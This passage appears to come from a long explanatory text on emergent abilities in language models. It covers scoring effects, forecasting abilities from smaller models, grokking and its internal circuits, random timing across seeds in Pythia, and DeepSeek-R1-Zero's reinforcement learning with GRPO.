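| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
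| Three one-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | under 10% | 21.3% |

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised sums from the internet, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for the three-digit problems in their test. They found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. But they searched for just two ways of writing each problem, so they would have missed a table of sums in another layout. GPT-3's errors also suggest that it was calculating rather than recalling answers, since it often failed to carry a 1. This fits the argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that, with enough text, a general procedure for addition takes up less room than a list of answers.

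Jumps like this were the exception. On most tasks, Brown and colleagues saw fairly smooth improvement as the models grew, and scores on TriviaQA rose very smoothly. People also got gradually worse at telling the models' short news articles from human ones, falling from 76 percent correct with the smallest version to 52 percent with the largest, where guessing would give 50. Even for arithmetic, it is unclear whether the rise was steep or steady. Accuracy in three-digit addition went from 8 percent at 13 billion parameters to 80 percent at 175 billion, and OpenAI trained no versions between those sizes.

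### A predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used such results to describe a general problem. Developers can forecast a large model's loss, as Gwern did with his formula, but they can't forecast whether the model will be able to add, write working programs or help someone do harm.

A model's average loss can fall smoothly while one ability improves suddenly, because any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10 percent to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average over all text falls by only about 0.00002, which is too little to see on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where forecasters can predict the average temperature for a season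 much more reliably than the temperature on a single day.

Besides arithmetic, "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives two examples of abrupt improvement. One is the performance of DeepMind's language model Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25 percent. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent. The other example is a family of Google models that write programs. The share of their programs that solved the given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent as the model doubled in size from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very little improvement over the previous hundredfold increase. Both examples are weaker than they first appear, because the Gopher comparison skips from 6 to 280 billion parameters, leaving out a range of sizes as the GPT-3 comparison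 does, and the Google models still failed on 87 percent of attempts after their jump.

Ganguli and colleagues are more convincing about abilities that go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for them, which can happen even if performance doesn't rise steeply as models grow. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 to play a storyteller. Players found that with the right input they could get it to talk about any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

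The paper also describes an incentive to build larger models. Because loss falls predictably as models grow, and lower loss usually comes with better average performance, a company can spend a great deal on a larger model with some confidence that it will be better. This speeds up the production of models even though the company doesn't know which particular abilities they will have.

### A catalogue of emergent abilities

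In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected such cases and defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, a definition many later papers use. As training compute increases, performance on a task that requires such an ability stays close to random guessing up to some point and then rises well above it. They infer that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

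"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots eight few-shot tasks across GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. It also counts methods that help only large models as emergent abilities. Chain of thought was no better than asking for the answer directly until the model had around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and made much larger ones better. The table gives part of the paper's list, with the smallest scale at which each ability appeared.

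| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition improves when the model writes out its working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Mathematical word problems improve with chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
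| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Word in Context is the most useful of these as a record of surprise, because researchers had written down an explanation for GPT-3's failure before a later model succeeded. With one example in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and they suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which reads in one direction like GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute. The version with 540 billion parameters scored well above chance, and much better than the version with 62 billion, so the task did not require a model that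 reads in both directions.

The scales in the table can change, because an ability that first appears in a very large model may later appear in a much smaller one. Wei and colleagues count 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest that better training data and some differences in architecture explain this.

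Whether an ability has appeared also depends on how accurate a model must be to count as having it. Wei and colleagues date three-digit addition and subtraction to the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, which got 8 percent of the additions right. That is far better than guessing but too unreliable for practical use. Researchers also define "emergent" differently. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a survey of definitions, which include any ability that a model has without explicit training for it and any ability that appears suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-2's French was emergent in the first sense, but it may not have appeared suddenly.

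### How scoring can produce a jump

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's expected score is *p*¹⁰.

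| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Improving from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors in a typical answer, but the model still fails nine times in ten. Improving from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two more errors, and the model now usually succeeds. To someone who looks only at the last column, the model appears to go from being unable to do the task to being able to do it.

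Schaeffer and colleagues put this in terms of model size. Let *N* be the number of parameters, and suppose the loss per token falls as a power law, (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting a token right is then *e* raised to the power of minus the loss. For an answer with *L* tokens:

probability of a perfect answer = (*e*^(−loss))^*L*

The longer the answer, the later and more steeply this curve rises on the usual kind of graph. Small tests exaggerate this effect, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions and so appear to have no ability.

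Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump in a different way. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the model's accuracy on that question jumps from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better).

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because one mistake in a calculation often leads to others. They therefore tested the idea on real models, having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With a much larger set of problems, even the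 small models were somewhat better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula implies.

They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had taken many of their cases. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on it appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules, since a rule used everywhere would also turn up in most of the jumps. A second check avoids this problem. When they took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump in multiple choice and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose, by choosing a scoring rule harsh enough to make small image networks appear to acquire abilities suddenly, which nobody had reported in computer vision.

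The argument explains only part of GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic. If a sum has three digits and the model gets each right independently, then 8 percent perfect answers means about 43 percent accuracy per digit, and 80 percent means about 93 percent. These figures are rough, because half of the sums have a fourth digit and GPT-3 writes tokens, not digits. Still, the improvement is large even when measured per digit. It looks sudden mainly because there were no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues list too few large models as another reason abilities can seem to appear suddenly.

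### What the scoring argument leaves open

People often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a payment with one wrong digit is a serious error. The exact-match column in the table is the one that matters to them, and it goes from almost never to almost always within a modest range. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, and add that for some tasks it may be hard to find a measure that improves smoothly.

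A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if somebody has chosen it beforehand. This is easy for addition, because each problem has one right answer and a researcher can look up the probability the model gives to each token in it. It is harder for a task like breaking into a computer network, which has many possible solutions, because the model may find one that nobody has listed. A forecaster also has to know how the measure translates into success. Wei and colleagues had measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks, and found that it improved in small models whose accuracy was no better than chance. They still could not work out from this when accuracy would start to rise.

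Multiple-choice tests illustrate why capabilities are hard to predict. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), the difficulty comes from the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose the right option's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The model will now pick it if the strongest wrong option stays at 0.25, but not if that option rises to 0.35. A forecast based only on the right option's probability can't distinguish these cases.

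Some jumps also remain under smoother scoring. Snell and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy for MMLU and for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that careful scoring removes some of the irregularity but not all of it. Before calling an ability emergent, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, recommends checking that the jump remains with a different scoring rule, with different prompts, and when easy and hard questions are plotted separately. The evidence is stronger if the large model also solves the task by a different internal method from the small one. Researchers can study these internal methods most closely in small networks.

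Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the published examples, in my reading of the evidence.

Their result undermines the claim that models usually change abruptly as they grow, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that a useful ability can appear with little warning.

### Predicting abilities from smaller models

An ability is predictable in practice if someone can forecast a large model's score on a task before the model is trained. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's attempt to do this with GPT-4. OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss by fitting a power law to smaller models. Before training finished, it also registered a forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

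OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the share of attempts that passed, rather than the share itself. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 10 percent counts for as much as going from 10 to 100, so progress is visible even while a model still fails nearly every time. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only if the small models succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

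The report also includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, where extending the trend would have predicted the wrong direction. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone takes a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $20, and wins. The right answer is that it was a bad bet. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the examples in the prompt, the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so a model can easily learn the wrong rule and judge by the outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

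OpenAI's method works for abilities that small models already have to some degree. Snell and colleagues attempted the harder problem of predicting when a model will first do better than chance, using only models that don't. They noticed that if you fine-tune a model on examples of a task, it starts to succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining than it would with a prompt alone, and that more examples move this point earlier still. They describe accuracy with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

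accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

Here *B* is roughly the score from guessing, *E* is the pretraining loss at which accuracy begins to rise, and *A* is how steeply it rises after that. They fine-tuned many weak models on different amounts of data, *D*, and fitted a curve for how *E* depends on it:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

Finally, they extended this curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

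They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, using MMLU, CommonsenseQA, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the curves to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model, which all scored at or close to chance, and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. By leaving out the better snapshots, they found that the method works as far ahead as 4.3 times the training compute for MMLU, 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for CoLA and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA.

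This is real progress, but the forecasts cover only a short range of compute. GPT-3's full version used over 13 times as much compute as the next smaller one, so a forecast reaching four times the compute would not have covered the four- and five-digit sums, which Wei and colleagues say first appeared in the full model. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with the thousandfold range that OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to appear. They also knew in advance that models would learn all four tasks. They made only one forecast without knowing the outcome, for a set of hard programming problems called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model of the same kind would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained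 that model, so the forecast remains untested. The method also requires training examples for the task, so someone must already have thought of the task.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often pretraining loss can be used to forecast task performance. They reanalysed published data on the two and found a nearly linear relationship, after a suitable transformation, in 39 percent of cases. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. Some of the other 61 percent may still be predictable because they follow a different curve, but a forecaster who has only the small models can't be sure which curve applies.

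The link between pretraining loss and ability has been more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes work from 2025 which found that models with the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens, provided they learned from the same data. This does not hold when the data differ. Snell and colleagues compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training text, measuring the loss of both on the same outside collection of web pages. The second series began to succeed at MMLU and CommonsenseQA earlier than the first. Developers can therefore learn a lot from the loss if they keep the data fixed, but they often change the data to make a new model better at something.

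## Small networks that learn suddenly after long training

OpenAI had to train a separate network for each size of GPT-3 it compared. Researchers can also follow one small network through a very long training run, keeping the data and procedure the same. If the network gains an ability late in the run, the extra training must be the reason. Another advantage of small networks is that people can sometimes work out exactly how one reaches its answers.

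### Success long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to complete tables of mathematical operations. Their main example was division modulo 97, where the numbers start again at 0 after 96, as the hours on a clock do after 12. In this arithmetic, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 is 100, which is 3 more than 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50.

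There are 9,312 such divisions. Power and colleagues trained the network on half of them and tested it on the other half. The network was a transformer with about 400,000 parameters. GPT-3 and most other language models are also transformers.

The network got almost all the training examples right in fewer than 1,000 updates, but it did no better than guessing on the unseen ones. Its loss on the unseen examples kept rising until about the 100,000th update, and many practitioners would have stopped training long before then. Its answers on these examples improved only later, and were almost all correct by about the millionth update. The data, the network's design and the update rule stayed the same throughout. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

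The improvement looks very abrupt on the graph partly because the training axis is logarithmic, so the stretch from 100,000 to a million updates takes up only a small part of the graph even though it makes up nine tenths of the run.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When the network learns from a large share of the table, it improves on seen and unseen examples at about the same time. With a smaller share, improvement on unseen examples takes much longer. For one operation, when the share was between 25 and 30 percent, removing 1 percent of the data lengthened the delay by 40 to 50 percent. Going from 30 to 25 percent would make it five to eight times as long. For another operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network had still only memorised its examples after 100,000 updates, even with 95 percent of the table. Before the improvement, a network that will eventually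 find the rule can have the same scores as one that won't.

### How a network learned to add

To find out what happens during the delay, Nanda, Chan and colleagues analyzed the inner workings of a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They had trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums for 40,000 epochs, or passes through all the training examples. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply after about 10,000 epochs.

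The network turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes:

angle = 2π*ka* ÷ 113

Counting up by 113 brings the angle back to where it started, as addition modulo 113 requires. The network represents *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of their angles, and combines these using identities from school trigonometry, such as:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

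This gives the position of *a* + *b* on the circle. For every possible answer *c*, the network then calculates cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

One frequency can't reliably pick out the right answer. At *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at *k* = 35 it scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the results. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

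Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting parts of the network's output. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, and its loss fell by 70 percent when the researchers deleted everything else.

The researchers then calculated two quantities for earlier versions of the network. The restricted loss is the loss with only the five key frequencies left in the output, and it falls as the rotation method starts to work. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with only those five frequencies removed, and it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

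| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Internal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | restricted loss high, excluded loss falling |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | restricted loss starts to fall, excluded loss rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | restricted loss keeps falling, excluded loss levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular calculation. The circuit for rotation was forming for 8,000 epochs while the test score stayed flat. The score improved only once the network was losing its memorised answers.

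Nanda and colleagues attribute this sudden learning to weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. The last term in AlphaGo Zero's loss has a similar effect. Computing answers by rotation requires smaller parameters than memorising them, so training keeps favouring rotation even after the network gets every training example right. Gwern makes a similar argument about how language models learn addition.

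Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues had turned it off for their million-update run. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) emphasised the overall size of the parameters. They made networks grok on images, language and molecules, and eliminated the delay in arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, explains that researchers can induce grokking or eliminate the delay by controlling the size of the parameters at the start. So the long delay depends partly on how researchers set up the training.

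### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Someone tracking the restricted loss would have known thousands of epochs in advance that the network was learning to add. This suggests that people could foresee some sudden abilities by measuring the right thing inside a network. But nobody could have tracked this loss during training, because calculating it requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by analysing the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual order of work. Even with their measures, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

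Two of their other measures don't require knowing the five frequencies. The first, the sum of the squared parameters, fell smoothly while the circuit formed, but it doesn't show what the network is learning. The second, how far the parameters were concentrated on a few frequencies, rose sharply only during cleanup, which is too late to give much warning. A researcher would also have to suspect that frequencies mattered before measuring it.

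Researchers can sometimes derive the measure from theory first. In a parity problem, a network has to determine whether certain bits in a string contain an odd number of ones. Nanda and colleagues describe earlier researchers who proved that training would strengthen a particular mechanism for solving this problem, and based a measure on that mechanism. A graph of the result in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* shows the weights on the relevant bits growing gradually while the error drops abruptly. However, the researchers knew which bits mattered because they had designed the task.

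One theory treats grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and a more efficient one that generalises. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this theory predicted two further effects, which experiments confirmed. One is ungrokking, in which a network loses its ability to generalise when training continues on too little data. The other is semi-grokking, in which the network generalises late and only partially.

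Researchers may also be able to find warning signs without looking inside a model. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared 56 language models on multiple-choice tests where average scores stay flat and then rise. They found that during the flat period, scores on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. By extending the two trends separately, they could forecast the rise using only models below the threshold where it begins. But they had located that threshold by eye, from a graph that included the larger models.

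### Many sudden gains, one smooth curve

Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out that one ability can improve suddenly without disturbing a language model's smooth loss curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, went further and proposed that the whole curve is made up of such sudden gains. They assume that knowledge comes in separate units, called quanta, which a network has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently useful ones first, and their usefulness follows a power law:

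share of tokens that need skill *k* ∝ 1 ÷ *k*^(α + 1)

If α = 1, the second skill is useful a quarter as often as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as often. Suppose each token depends on exactly one skill, and its loss is 1 until the network learns that skill and 0 afterwards.

| Skills learned | Share of tokens that need the latest skill | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.39 |
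| 2 | 15% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.00061 |

Learning the hundredth skill lowers the average loss by only 0.00006, but learning ten times as many skills reduces the loss to about a tenth of its earlier value. In general, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to *n*^(−α) after the network has learned *n* skills. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the loss also follows a power law in network size.

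Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of 500 parity problems, some much more common than others. The networks learned each problem suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues then looked at Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. Across the first six sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the loss by about 17 percent. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. That may be true, but it makes their theory hard to test, because a sudden improvement can then be attributed to one quantum and a gradual improvement to several. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

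A more direct test was inconclusive. It grouped 10,000 tokens by the skill each seemed to require. The quanta model implies that the sizes of these groups follow a power law, with an expected exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps.

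If the quanta model is right, researchers could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text, but only for skills they had already thought of.

### Random timing in language models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for sudden learning in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They studied ten models of each size, trained from different random starting parameters (known as seeds). EleutherAI had saved copies of each model during training, mostly 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000.

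The study used four simple tasks: repeating a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary. A model counted as able to do a task if its most likely next token was correct.

All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to repeat the numbers. Only some of the smaller models did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the training step at which a model learned varied widely from seed to seed. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a less technical account of the same research, describes one of the largest models. The probability that model gave to the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval.

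The measure is a probability, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jump. But the result comes from a single prompt, and the researchers found that the jump happens at different times for different prompts of the same task, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. The saved copies are also about 2 billion tokens of training apart, and the change may look gradual if copies were saved more often.

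Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much the calculation at one token draws on each earlier token. Before the model could repeat the numbers, two of the relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied.

To test whether such changes caused the ability, the researchers took attention patterns from the first saved copy of the model that could do a task and substituted them into the copy just before it. Substituting the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence about the cause, but it brings the ability forward by only one saved copy. The method can't forecast an ability that the model has yet to learn, because it needs patterns from a later copy that already has the ability.

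The researchers think that training has to search for the right pattern. In one of their artificial tasks, each output depends on certain bits of a 16-bit input. There are 560 ways to choose 3 of the 16 bits and 12,870 ways to choose 8. Networks had the most trouble with intermediate numbers of bits, which allow the most combinations. With 32-bit inputs, they learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless the pattern was very simple. When the researchers steered the networks' attention towards the correct bits, the networks learned almost immediately. Adding more attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance of finding the pattern, and this could explain why larger models learn earlier. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studies a similar task and finds that repetition in the training data also helps networks learn such patterns.

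Random variation also affects comparisons between model sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, most models scored either high or low, with few in between. Depending on the random seeds, a graph of performance against size could show steady improvement or a sudden jump. OpenAI published results for only one model at each size of GPT-3, so luck may have contributed to the jump in arithmetic.

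*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) provides weaker evidence. Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics of its output changed together, though the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Around the same time, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. A word counted as correct only if every letter was right, so a smooth improvement in predicting letters could still have produced a jump, although Hong and Hong argue that their continuous statistics rule out such a scoring effect.

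### From small networks to frontier models

Grokking in its original form is unlikely to be common in the pretraining of frontier models. It occurs when a network trains repeatedly on a small set of examples, whereas a language model trains on a vast amount of varied text. In both Power's and Nanda's experiments, the delay disappeared with enough data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports a similar result for a reasoning task, where models with enough suitable data did equally well without the long extra training.

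A related delay may still occur. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) followed models with 35 to 130 million parameters as they learned five kinds of grammatical rule. To look for late generalisation, the researchers had to replace the usual split between training and test examples with a substitute based on what the models had encountered in the training text. Baherwani and colleagues point out that the Pythia results are a different phenomenon. In grokking, the loss on the training examples is already low when the ability appears, whereas in abrupt learning that loss suddenly falls.

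The difference in size is also a reason for caution, since GPT-3 has over 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study, and current models do much harder things than copy numbers. Larger models were more consistent on the copying task, so easy abilities may be quite predictable in frontier models. But performance on tasks a frontier model can barely do might be as erratic as copying was in the smallest Pythia models. Testing this directly would require training the same frontier model several times from different seeds, which would be extremely expensive.

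Pythia models of the same size ended training with similar losses, yet some had learned to copy numbers and others had not. This is compatible with the finding that models with equal loss have about the same abilities overall, because differences on individual tasks can average out. A developer with a single trained model would still have to test each ability separately.

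## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reasoning learned from right and wrong answers

The Pythia models learned to copy numbers during pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, gained much of its ability later, in post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the researchers gave a base model problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format. They showed it no worked examples of reasoning. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions, went back over its earlier steps more often, and solved far more problems.

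In September 2024, OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it kept most of the method private. DeepSeek published its procedure and the trained model, so outsiders could study what the training had added. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. One reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said the company "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

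### The base model and the rewards

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. Training gave equal weight to two rewards, one for using the markers and one for being right. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. In programming, a program ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether they are correct.

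Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. AlphaGo Zero similarly trained without human games, but its network started with random weights, whereas DeepSeek's base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This data included a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that it contained many examples of written reasoning. Some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

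### How GRPO works

The update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and the rule compares these answers with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model gives four answers, all in the right format. All four get the same format reward, which cancels out, so only correctness matters.

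| Answer | Reward for correctness | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 368 | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The update makes the tokens of the first solution more likely and those of the other three less likely. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare. If three of the four answers had been right, each right one would have had an advantage of only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.

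If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards such groups of answers. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play.

The next step is to change the parameters so as to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

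min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × drift

The ratio is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and clipping keeps it within set limits. With an upper limit of 1.2, for example, making the correct answer 50 percent more likely would count the same as making it 20 percent more likely, so there is little benefit to a large change in a single update. The last term is a small penalty for differing from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version every 400 updates, which let the model change a lot over the whole run.

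GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average, rather than using a second network to estimate progress, like the one in hide-and-seek. DeepSeek left out that network because it is hard to judge a long solution halfway through when the model may still revise it. Leaving it out also saves memory and computation. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which step made the difference. But if checking a result makes a correct answer more likely, then over many problems training will raise the probability of the tokens that begin a check more often than it lowers it.

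For each update, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The run lasted 10,400 updates, so it used about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

### What changed during training

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high school students, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 percent at the start of training to 77.9 percent at the end. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7 percent. On the easier problems in MATH, a set of contest problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, the model soon reached 90 to 95 percent. On the hardest grade, it improved from about 55 to 90 percent over the course of training.

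DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text may have included the AIME problems. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question, but acknowledges that this would miss paraphrases. Results on a Chinese olympiad held after the base model's data cutoff are therefore better evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Zero got 88.1 percent right, compared with 43.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which was made from the same base model by ordinary post-training.

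The model's solutions also grew to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The model became famous for a passage in which it stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation. The researchers wrote that this was an aha moment for them too.

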